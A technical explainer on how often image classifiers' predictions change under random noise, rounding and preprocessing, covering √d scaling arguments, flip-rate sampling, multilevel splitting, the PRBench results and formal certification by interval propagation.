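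Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(d/m) rule on LeNet with MNIST digits, LeNet with CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 with ImageNet photographs, using 1,000 images for each network. With m between 1% and 100% of d, the average measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. The agreement is close, but the experiment does not reach the purely random case, m = 1, because 1% of d is still about 1,500 dimensions for an ImageNet picture. When they estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices of the boundary, the condition held for m around 0.1% of d, or about 150 dimensions. The condition for m = 1 is about 150 times stricter.

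Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature limit with a weaker requirement, that the boundary be "locally approximately flat". Let x* be the point of the boundary closest to x. Within a distance η of x, the boundary must lie between two planes parallel to its tangent at x*, at 1 − γ and 1 + γ times the distance from x to x*. The linear theorems then hold with the gradient of f at x* in place of w, and with bounds widened by the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ. The requirement may fail for a few noise directions as long as it holds with high probability.

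"Locally" covers a large region here, because η must be at least as large as the noise that is tolerable under the theorem. If the boundary is 0.1 levels away in the worst direction and the theorem allows errors of 25 levels per pixel, the boundary must stay nearly flat for noise of that size too.

With more than two classes, noise can push the input over any of several boundaries. Franceschi and colleagues account for this by dividing ε by the number of rival classes in the lower bound. For 1,000 classes and ε = 1.5%, z_ε rises from 2.17 to about 4.17 in the Gaussian approximation, which roughly halves the guaranteed tolerance. The correction assumes all 999 rivals are as close as the nearest one. The uncorrected bound still held in their experiments.

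### Experiments by Franceschi and colleagues

| Test | Model and images | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓp noise, linear | Digits 0–4 against 5–9, 84% accuracy; 1,000 MNIST images | Tolerance at ε = 1.5% for many values of p | One fitted constant, 0.72, matches all p closely |
| ℓp noise, deep network | VGG-19; 200 ImageNet images | The same, with the constant kept at 0.72 | Again a close match |
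| Rounding | VGG-19; 8,000 ImageNet images | Fewest bits that preserve the label | Close to the prediction; about 3 bits for most images |
| Brightness-dependent noise | VGG-19; 30,000 ImageNet images | Tolerance at ε = 15%, as a multiple of the distance r | Mostly between ½√d and 2√d, sometimes higher |

In the second test, Franceschi and colleagues took the constant they had fitted to a linear model of small digits and used it unchanged for a deep network with about 190 times as many inputs. The constant still fit, which supports the √d scaling for truly random noise. They could not compute the network's worst-case distances exactly, so they estimated them with a search algorithm, which can overestimate a distance but never underestimate it.

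For rounding, they turn the tolerated step into a number of bits. With ζ₀ = 0.72,

Δ = (2ζ₀/√π) · √d · t*, and the number of bits is log₂(255/Δ).

Doubling the worst-case distance saves one bit. They found the actual number of bits for each image by trying one rounding level after another.

The rounding in this test differed from the theory in its dithering and its choice of levels. Franceschi and colleagues used minimum-variance quantisation, which fits the levels to the picture's values, whereas the formula assumes evenly spaced levels. Fitted levels cause smaller errors than the same number of evenly spaced ones, so the result of about 3 bits may be somewhat optimistic for a device that simply drops the lower bits.

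In the brightness test, they added noise only to pixels above a brightness threshold, with variance proportional to the pixel's value, as in shot noise. They scaled the noise so that every image received the same total amount, spread over many pixels in a bright image and concentrated on a few in a dark one. At ε = 15%, the Gaussian formula predicts a tolerance of 0.96√d times the distance, well within their range of ½√d to 2√d.

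The images that exceeded 2√d, and so tolerated more noise than predicted, had many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their position is related to the decision boundary. If the network gives the background little weight, noise there has little effect on the prediction. Underestimating the tolerance was harmless in this case, but if the noise were concentrated on the main object, the theory would presumably overestimate it.

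### A worked example

An example image has d = 150,528 and a worst-case distance of t* = 0.1 levels, so a coordinated change of 0.1 levels per pixel flips its label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* reports a Euclidean distance of about 0.3% of the image's length for VGG-19. With a typical pixel value of 100, that is 0.3 levels per pixel (RMS), so the example image is somewhat more fragile than average.

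The square root of d is 388. With random Gaussian weights, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 0.80 × 388 ≈ 310, so the Euclidean distance to the boundary is 0.1 × 310 = 31 levels. To keep the flip probability at or below 1.5%, the noise can have a standard deviation of at most 31/2.17 = 14.3 levels per pixel. Rounding with step Δ produces noise with a standard deviation of Δ/√12, so Δ can be about 49 levels. The rounding error can then reach almost 25 levels in either direction, about 250 times the worst-case distance of 0.1 levels.

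The result depends strongly on how the classifier spreads its weights:

| Weights | ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ | Tolerated step Δ for t* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 equal in size | 388 | 62 levels |
| Random Gaussian | 310 | 49 levels |
| 1,000 equal weights, the rest zero | 32 | 5 levels |
| A single weight | 1 | 0.2 levels |

The formula of Franceschi and colleagues gives a smaller step of (2 × 0.72/√π) × 388 × 0.1 ≈ 32 levels, which corresponds to 3.0 bits instead of 2.4.

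The gap comes from the constant ζ₀, which covers everything the formula doesn't calculate, including the dependence on ε and a factor of √2 from the theory of random weights. For random Gaussian weights and ε = 1.5%, the central limit theorem gives ζ₀ = 1.13 for cube-shaped noise (p = ∞) and 0.65 for round noise (p = 2). Franceschi and colleagues used 0.72 for every p.

Since 0.72 fitted the digit classifier well even at p = ∞, the classifier's weights were probably less evenly spread than Gaussian ones. For cube-shaped noise, 0.72 is exactly right when ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 0.51√d, compared with 0.80√d for Gaussian weights. Gaussian weights on about 41% of the inputs and zero on the rest would give this lower ratio. That is plausible for digits, whose border pixels are nearly always black and carry little information. The fit to VGG-19 suggests something similar for photographs, so 32 levels is probably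 the better estimate for a trained network.

### From one image to a collection

So far, ε has applied to a single image at a known distance from the boundary. Developers usually want the flip rate over a collection, where some images lie far from the boundary and others almost on it.

Let p(u) be the density of the Euclidean distance u ≥ 0 between an input and the boundary, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the boundary. With independent errors, σ is simply the noise per pixel. An input at distance u flips with probability Φ(−u/σ), so the flip rate is

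∫ p(u) Φ(−u/σ) du, with the integral running from 0 to ∞.

If σ is small, only inputs very near the boundary contribute, and p(u) can be replaced by p(0). Substituting u = σv leaves p(0)·σ times the integral of Φ(−v) from 0 to ∞, which equals 1/√(2π). Hence

flip rate ≈ p(0) · σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 · p(0) · σ.

Here p must be the density of the unsigned distance, which counts inputs on both sides of the boundary together.

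Unless there is a gap in the data around the decision boundary, the share of predictions that flip is proportional to the size of the noise, and even very small noise flips some of them. About 98% of the flips come from inputs within two noise standard deviations of the boundary, and predictions for inputs farther away rarely change.

As an illustration, suppose distances follow an exponential distribution with a median of 31 levels, so that the image in the worked example is typical. The flip rates are then:

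| Bits | Noise per pixel (σ) | Flip probability of the median image | Flip rate of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 levels | Practically zero | 0.26% |
| 5 | 2.3 levels | Practically zero | 2.0% |
| 3 | 9.2 levels | 0.04% | 7.3% |

At 3 bits the typical image keeps its label, but about one in 14 changes. The short formula overestimates this rate at 8.2%, because 9.2 levels is no longer very small compared with the distances. The distribution is invented, but the pattern is the same for any collection with inputs close to the boundary. So it can be true that most images tolerate 3 bits even when several per cent change labels.

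Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, gives a general framework for this idea. Huang defines the vulnerable mass as the share of the data that a change of size δ or less can carry to the boundary, and studies how it grows with δ. With Euclidean distance, p(0) is its growth rate at δ = 0. Huang also distinguishes whether a path to the boundary exists from whether a particular process follows it. Random noise follows such a path only some of the time. A share p(0)σ of the inputs lies within σ of the boundary, and the flip rate is 40% of that share.

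The formula also applies to non-Gaussian noise and to deterministic changes. If a change moves each input towards or away from the boundary by an amount D, and D doesn't depend on how close the input already is, the flip rate is about ½·p(0) times the average of |D|. A fixed difference between two decoders therefore flips predictions at the same rate as random noise with the same average |D|.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure robustness without using a decision boundary. They estimate an upper bound on a network's mean squared error under a given perturbation of its inputs. This bound suits models that output a number, but it is less informative for classifiers, because the same output error may flip many labels or none, depending on how many inputs are near the boundary.

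### How well the assumptions hold

The boundary seems nearly flat along most directions. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the curvature in every direction at the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small networks. Most curvatures were close to zero and a few were large. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also reports that the boundary is far from the image in most random slices through the input space.

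Theory alone doesn't guarantee this flatness. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that a boundary can become exponentially more curved as a network gets deeper, but its analysis concerns networks with random weights and the most strongly curved directions. A few such directions matter little for random noise, because each receives about 1/d of the noise's squared length. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, curvature shifts the boundary on average by ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures over all directions. Many slight bends the same way could therefore do more harm than one sharp bend.

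The newest measurements show that the boundary is not a single plane. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 images and searched for the nearest boundary point to each, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. With one flat boundary, the search would have failed after the first direction, since every direction perpendicular to the first runs parallel to the boundary. Ten classes with flat boundaries would allow at most nine directions.

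This finding limits the flat model but doesn't refute the √d result for random noise, because fifty directions out of 3,072 receive only 1.6% of the squared length of independent noise. Paiton and colleagues also found much less curvature in random subspaces than in those their search had selected. Adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case perturbations, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter. It affected the boundary more than the network's architecture or accuracy did.

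The assumption that the gradient points in a typical direction is less well supported. From 100 training images, Fawzi and colleagues extracted the 200 directions in which the boundary curves most, and found that it curves in the same directions near other images. These directions make up 6.5% of the input space's dimensions. A random perturbation has 25% of its length in them, as geometry predicts, but adversarial perturbations had 60 to 64%, so the gradient lies disproportionately in these directions. Noise within them flipped far more labels than noise outside them. In a flat model, the measured percentages imply that noise within these directions moves the score about three times as much as outside noise of the same length.

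*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also concludes that networks use the strongly curved directions as features of the classes and barely respond to the flat ones. The effect of real input noise thus depends on which patterns it contains. The leading directions in the 2017 measurements look like small patches of stripes. JPEG errors are also striped, so they may overlap with the sensitive directions more than random noise does, though Fawzi and colleagues did not measure this. They did find that the image gradient, which is roughly the change caused by a tiny shift of the picture, had 22 to 24% of its length in the sensitive directions, slightly less than random noise. If two resizing programs differ mainly by a small shift, switching between them may therefore do no more damage than random noise of the same size.

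The errors do not have to be independent, because noise and gradient enter the result only through w·n. It is enough for one of them to have a random direction, however structured the other is. For example, a fixed noise pattern is as harmless as random noise of the same RMS if the gradient has a random direction. The √d advantage shrinks only when the noise and the gradient share a structure. If the rounding errors and the weights are both constant within each block of 8 by 8 pixels, the standard deviation of w·n rises by a factor of 8, and the tolerated step in the worked example falls from 49 levels to about 6.

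A toy problem in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* shows how harmful noise can be when all the pixels share it. Each image contains one vertical or one horizontal line, and every pixel is slightly brighter than neutral in the vertical class and slightly darker in the horizontal class. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels is always right. With 2,500 pixels, the difference from neutral is 0.002, on a scale where the line has a brightness of 1. The classifier withstands independent noise of about 0.04 per pixel at ε = 1%, but darkening the whole image by slightly more than 0.002 makes it classify every vertical line as horizontal.

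Neural networks are similarly vulnerable to single fixed patterns that change the predicted labels of many different images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) finds that flat decision boundaries cannot fully explain this vulnerability.

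## Estimating the chance of a changed prediction by sampling

A developer can test a classifier by adding random noise to many copies of an input, running the classifier on each copy and counting how many predictions change. The test requires no access to the model's weights and no assumption about the shape of its decision boundary. It does require a noise distribution, and the result holds only for that distribution.

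### Counting flips

If the prediction for one photograph flips in k of N independent draws, the natural estimate of the flip probability p is k/N. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson published a confidence interval for p that uses exact binomial probabilities, so it also works when flips are rare. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which k or fewer flips has a probability of 2.5%. The lower end is the value at which k or more flips has that probability. For 12 flips in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 1.2% and the interval runs from 0.6% to 2.1%.

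When no draw flips the prediction, only an upper limit is of interest. The probability of seeing no flips in N draws is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

With 3,000 draws, the bound on the chance of a changed prediction is about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million draws. At 1,000 predictions a second, that is 50 minutes for one image and nearly a year for a test set of 10,000. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to estimate the range of values inside a network. For the range to cover at least a share R of the possible inputs with confidence ψ, it requires at least ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R) draws, which is 2,995 when ψ is 95% and R is 99.9%.

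Measuring a small probability takes more draws than bounding it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability p with a typical error of 10% of p takes about 100/p draws. So estimating a flip probability of one in 100,000 with that precision takes about 10 million draws.

### Multilevel splitting for rare flips

Multilevel splitting reduces this cost by breaking one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. They give every noisy input a value s, the highest score of any rival class minus the score of the original class. While the prediction holds, s is negative, and it reaches zero at the decision boundary. The procedure then runs as follows:

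1. Draw N noisy versions of the input and compute s for each.
2. Choose a level that the top 10% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Change the noise in each copy by many small random steps. Reject any step that takes s below the level, and accept the others at a rate that preserves the original noise distribution (the Metropolis–Hastings rule). The copies then spread out over the region above the level.
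5. Set a higher level from the new values of s and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The estimated flip probability is the product of the shares of samples that survive each level, multiplied by the share of the last group that flips. If 10% survive each of five levels and 30% of the last group flip, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

Every random step needs a run of the network, so the method is worth using only for very rare flips. In their main test, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 copies and up to 1,000 steps per copy, or up to 10 million runs for each new level. At a flip probability of one in a million, the method needs about 50 million runs, while plain sampling needs 100 million for a 10% error. At one in a trillion, the method needs about 110 million runs, while plain sampling needs 100 trillion.

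One test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already determined whether any input violates each of 500 properties of this network, and 172 had violations. Splitting found a violation for all 172, taking about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations. In another test, on a network with about 2 million parameters and small photographs from CIFAR-100, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate. Its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling with 5 million draws, which took about an hour.

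If no noise can flip the prediction, the levels approach zero without reaching it, so the procedure would never end. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. A reported zero gives a weaker guarantee than a Clopper–Pearson bound because the copies may not have spread out properly. Splitting could also miss a small region of flips surrounded by inputs with low values of s, since it discards those inputs early.

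The method therefore depends on a value that rises gradually as inputs approach failure. Wang, Dong and colleagues learn this value from the network's internal representations of known failures and normal inputs. On handwritten digits, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with traditional splitting, which used a hand-designed value and consistently counted too many failures. Their statistical guarantee limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true probability. At 95% confidence, an inequality of this kind shows that the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate, but a safety argument needs an upper limit on the true probability.

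### Probabilistic robustness

Sala, Kabir and colleagues define an early measure of this kind, the "same classification probability", in *Don't Fear the Bit Flips*. They study simple classifiers that use only yes-or-no features, where noise reverses each feature with a known probability. Computing the measure exactly would require checking all 2ⁿ patterns of errors in n features, so they approximate it without sampling, by grouping features with similar effects on the score. In one example with two features, each reversed 10% of the time, the classification stays the same with probability 0.900. Error correction on the slightly more informative feature raises this probability to 0.991, while the same correction on the other feature does not change it, because the first feature always decides the class.

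Most later work measures whether the prediction stays correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define the probabilistic robustness of an input x with true label y as

PR(x) = P(g(x + n) = y), with the noise n drawn from a distribution ω.

The distribution normally limits the noise to a maximum size γ, such as 8 pixel levels in either direction. If the classifier gets an input right without noise, 1 − PR(x) is the flip probability. If it gets the input wrong, PR(x) is the chance that noise corrects the prediction. These two probabilities have little to do with each other.

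Average robustness over a dataset can hide large differences between inputs. An average of 99% could mean that every image's prediction has a 1% chance of changing, or that the predictions for 1% of the images always change. The second case is worse for a person whose photograph is in that 1%, and repeating the prediction with fresh noise won't help. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of inputs whose individual robustness reaches a threshold, such as 99%.

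The two figures need different sampling plans. Let pᵢ be the flip probability of image i, and suppose a developer makes m draws for each of N images. The variance of the measured average is

[Var(pᵢ) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/m] / N.

Extra draws per image reduce only the second term, so the best use of a fixed number of predictions is to test as many images as possible, with one draw each. Treating repeated draws as independent images makes the interval far too narrow. For example, if 5 of 100 images always flip and the others never do, 100 draws per image produce 500 flips in 10,000 predictions. The Clopper–Pearson interval for those counts is 4.6% to 5.4%, but the correct interval, for 5 images out of 100, is 1.6% to 11.3%.

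Estimating how often a single image's prediction changes takes many draws. Zhang and colleagues use 100 per image, so an image meets the 99% threshold if its prediction changes at most once. An image with a 3% chance of a changed prediction on each draw would pass about 19% of the time, and one with a 0.5% chance would fail about 9% of the time. Even if the prediction never changes, 100 draws establish only that the chance of a change is below about 3%.

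### Training methods in PRBench

PRBench compares 13 training methods across 229 models, seven image datasets and ten network designs. Besides standard training, the methods include noise training and adversarial training. Noise training adds random noise to each training image. A variant called CVaR draws 20 noisy versions of each image and emphasises those with the largest errors. Adversarial training uses worst-case perturbations, usually found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases the model's error. A hybrid method, AT-PR, runs several such searches and picks the result surrounded by the largest region of wrong predictions.

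The table gives results for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. KL-PGD is a variant of PGD training with a different search criterion. The attack column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The last two columns estimate the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under noise, calculated as clean accuracy times probabilistic robustness. These estimates are slightly low because noise occasionally corrects a wrong prediction.

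| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robustness, noise ±8 levels | Robustness, noise ±20 levels | All images right, ±8 | All images right, ±20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 92.6% | 72.3% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 87.8% | 88.7% | 78.9% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
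| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 86.1% | 84.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves both worst-case and probabilistic robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and that it generally beats methods designed for random noise. They cautiously suggest that separate training for random noise may have little practical use.

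That conclusion depends on their choice to average robustness only over images that the model classifies correctly without noise. They argue that a wrong prediction that survives noise isn't meaningful robustness. But this choice also means that images the model gets wrong without noise don't lower its score. When all images are counted, standard training beats PGD training by nine percentage points at ±8 levels, and training on uniform noise beats PGD training at both noise levels in the table. Training on Gaussian noise does better still, with about 90% of all images classified correctly at ±20 levels and about 80% at ±31, where PGD training also reaches about 80%.

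With standard training, ViT-Large, a pretrained image transformer with 307 million parameters, reaches 98.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It keeps 95.2% of its correct predictions under noise of ±20 levels, so it classifies about 94% of images correctly under this noise, compared with 87% after PGD training. AutoAttack still reduces its accuracy to zero. Adversarial training makes correct predictions more stable, but a model trained without it may give more correct answers under moderate noise.

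The advantage of PGD training also depends on the type of noise. On MNIST digits with Gaussian noise of up to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest limit tested, a PGD-trained model kept 90.4% of its correct predictions, while a model trained on Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, kept 99.5%. When Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST model to resist every perturbation of up to 0.1, its resistance to random noise of up to 0.2 improved, but its resistance to noise of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of training.

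### How the noise distribution affects the answer

Uniform noise of ±γ has the same distribution as the idealised error from rounding with a step of 2γ, so noise of ±8 levels corresponds to rounding to 4 bits, and ±16 levels to 3 bits. The PRBench figures are therefore useful for estimating the effect of rounding, provided the real rounding errors are as independent as the uniform model assumes.

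If errors are independent and the boundary is nearly flat, the central limit theorem implies that the shape of the noise distribution should matter little for a given RMS size. In PRBench, the standard ResNet-18 keeps 76% of its correct predictions under uniform noise with γ = 0.08 but only 62% under Gaussian noise with the same limit, probably because the Gaussian noise is larger overall. Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ, clipped at ±γ, has an RMS size of 0.72γ, compared with 0.58γ for uniform noise. If Zhang and colleagues generated it this way, Gaussian noise at γ = 0.08 should have about the same effect as uniform noise at γ = 0.10, and the measured figures of 61.9% and 61.7% are consistent with this. A test report should therefore state the RMS of its noise as well as the limit.

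When the size of the noise is unknown, a developer can test a range of sizes. Levene and Harris do this by treating the model as a black box. For each noise size, they perturb the whole test set repeatedly, compute the model's mean squared error each time, and take the value that 95% of the runs stay below. For classifiers, they use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. They divide the 95% value by the error without noise and plot the result against the noise size to get a robustness curve. In tests on five datasets, an S-shaped function fitted all the curves closely. They take the knee, where the function bends upward most sharply, as a practical limit for classifiers.

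When Levene and Harris added Gaussian noise to every pixel, the error bound for their MNIST classifier doubled at a noise size of 0.15 times each pixel's standard deviation. For a breast cancer classifier it doubled at 0.30, and for a heart disease classifier it had not quite doubled at 1.0. They rank MNIST as the least robust of their five datasets, but dividing by the original error makes accurate models look fragile. The MNIST model's Brier score started at 0.014, and its doubled score of 0.027 is far below the heart disease model's 0.106 without noise. The heart disease model also had an advantage because 19 of its 28 inputs were categories and received no noise.

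The curves bound mean squared error, not the number of changed predictions. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the error rises sharply but the prediction stays the same. In a two-class problem, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction and hardly affects the error. A bound on the average over a dataset also gives no information about any particular input.

Patterns shared between pixels can matter much more than the shape of the noise distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace the single distribution ω with a set Ω of possible distributions and report the lowest robustness over the set:

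min over ω in Ω of P(g(x + n) = y), with n drawn from ω.

This figure provably lies between worst-case robustness and robustness under any one distribution in the set Ω. If Ω contains every distribution within the noise limit, it includes one that always produces the most harmful perturbation, so the figure equals worst-case robustness. The figure therefore depends on which distributions the developer is willing to rule out.

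In practice, the search is limited to mixtures of Gaussian distributions. A small network outputs the mixture's parameters on a coarse grid, and interpolation enlarges the grid to image size, so the noise varies smoothly between neighbouring pixels. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the classifier's margin for the correct class, and a final test on new images estimates the robustness by ordinary sampling.

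These are the results for one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again as shares of the predictions that were correct without noise:

| Noise | ±4 levels | ±8 levels | ±16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform and independent | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Learned, same distribution for every image | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Learned, depends on the true label | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
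| Attack by PGD | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.1% |

At ±16 levels, the range of 3-bit rounding errors, 97% of correct predictions stay correct if the noise is independent, and 73% if it follows a harmful pattern common to all images. The 73% figure is the more relevant of the learned-noise results for deployment, since a camera or decoder can impose the same kind of error on every picture, but that error doesn't depend on the true label. It is still pessimistic, because a camera's errors are not tuned to mislead a classifier.

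The search can also fail to find the worst distribution. Noise that may depend on the image includes noise common to all images as a special case, so its true minimum cannot be higher. The search found a minimum of 84% for image-dependent noise and 73% for common noise, so it missed the worst image-dependent distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and it is lower than the usual ones, but it is not a guaranteed lower limit.

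It is better to sample from measured noise, where possible, than from a convenient formula. A developer can photograph a still scene repeatedly with the intended camera, subtract the average picture from each photograph and add the remaining differences to test images. These differences preserve the correlations that the camera's processing introduces. Subtracting the average also removes any constant error, so the developer has to test that separately.

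### Testing software pipelines

Sampling is a good way to estimate the effect of sensor noise, but not the effect of choosing between a few decoders and resizing methods. Each combination of decoder and resizing method produces the same errors on a given image every time, so running it again adds no information.

The tested pipelines are also not a random sample from a known population. A developer tests the libraries that are installed or popular, and next year's versions are not a random draw from this year's. Even if eight pipelines were a random sample and none changed a prediction, the zero-failure formula would only give an upper limit of 31% on the share of pipelines that do.

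Testing every combination of preprocessing and number format usually takes little computation. Three decoders, four resizing methods, two colour conversions and two number formats make 48 combinations. Running them all on 10,000 images takes 480,000 predictions, less than a sixth of the number needed to bound one image's flip probability at one in a million. Testing whole combinations is important because two small differences can add up or cancel.

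The result for each tested image is exact, so a confidence interval is needed only to estimate the flip rate on future images. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives this interval, with images in place of noise draws, provided that the test images are a random sample of those the system will receive. If none of 3,000 images flips under a given pipeline, the upper bound on that pipeline's flip rate is 0.1%. The developer can divide the 5% error allowance by 48 to get a bound that holds for all 48 pipelines at once, which raises the limit to 0.23%. Each pipeline's flip rate is more useful than the average over all of them, because a phone normally uses the same pipeline for every picture.

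Randomised smoothing also draws random noise, but it uses the counts to prove a bound for a modified classifier.

### Rules and standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article doesn't set a maximum flip rate or specify a noise distribution. Under the text adopted in 2024, it applies from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

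The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, groups the methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. Neither part sets a pass mark for all applications, so the developer has to choose and justify the noise and the acceptable failure rate.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is more relevant to changed inputs. It asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that the trained model is stable across them and robust in adverse ones. It also asks them to verify the model again after installing it on the target hardware and software.

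## Proving a bound for a given model

A certificate is a proof that, for one model and one input, a specified type of noise cannot change the prediction, or changes it with at most a specified probability. The √d estimate describes typical networks, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular one.

Rounding suits this kind of proof because its error is at most Δ/2 per value, where Δ is the rounding step, as long as no value falls outside the range of levels. A proof that no change of up to Δ/2 per value can alter the prediction therefore covers all rounding errors, including those that form bands or follow the picture. Such a proof is called a certificate, and its radius is the largest change per value that it covers. Rounding to 8 bits requires a radius of half a pixel level, and rounding to 3 bits requires 16 levels. If software discards the lowest bits instead of rounding, the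 error can be almost a full step, so the certificate needs twice the radius.

If the unrounded input is available, the developer can check whether rounding changes the prediction by running the classifier on both versions, without a proof. A certificate is useful when the original is unknown. The developer can centre the certificate on the rounded image, because the original lies within Δ/2 of that image.

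### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces each input with the range of values it could take and computes the resulting range of the output. Take the linear classifier f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 at the point (0.6, 0.4), where the score is 0.5 and a positive score means class A. With a rounding step of Δ = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.45. Then 2x₁ lies between 1.1 and 1.3, and −3x₂ between −1.35 and −1.05. The score therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so it stays positive and the prediction cannot change. Rounding can lower the score by at most (2 + 3) × Δ/2 = 2.5Δ, so the prediction cannot change for any Δ below 0.2.

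For a linear classifier this answer is exact, but for a neural network it usually isn't. Suppose a small network computes z₁ = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and outputs the score s = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). At (0.6, 0.4) the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With Δ = 0.1, z₁ lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and z₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Subtracting them puts s between −0.05 and 0.65, which includes negative values, so interval propagation gives no certificate.

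The prediction is actually safe. Interval propagation combined the lowest z₁ with the highest z₂, but these occur at different inputs. Keeping z₁ and z₂ as formulas instead of ranges gives s = x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, which is at least 0.3 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. This method certifies the prediction for any Δ below 0.2, compared with about 0.086 for interval propagation.

Many modern verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, therefore carry linear formulas through the network. ReLU bends at zero, so a neuron whose input can be either negative or positive has to be approximated. If its input z lies between −0.1 and 0.3, the verifier can use the fact that ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.75(z + 0.1) and never below z or zero. These bounds are safe but lose some precision at every layer. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier can treat z < 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, since ReLU is linear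 in each. This method, called branch and bound, can give an exact answer for ReLU networks, but each neuron split this way can double the number of cases.

### What verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools performed on a shared set of problems under time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 2,575 problems in the main track, producing proofs for 1,493 and counterexamples for 1,082. Many of these problems involved small networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance, which has only five inputs.

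The main track included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for small photographs from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with about 100 seconds allowed per image. An extended track included VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The VGG16 problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel, so the network's inclusion doesn't establish that tools can certify the rounding of a whole photograph. The extended track also had two small vision transformers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, tested on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to one pixel level, which would cover rounding to 7 bits. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer problems and left out images that a simpler method could already certify, so the success rates on those problems don't carry over to ordinary images.

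Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, report whole-test-set results for small networks trained to be easy to verify. On MNIST digits, 94.6% of images had a certificate with a radius of 0.1, or 25.5 pixel levels, which more than covers 3-bit rounding. On CIFAR-10, 44.7% had one with a radius of 2 levels, which covers 6-bit rounding. For photographs, worst-case proofs therefore fall far short of the 3-bit rounding at which Franceschi and colleagues found that most images keep their label.

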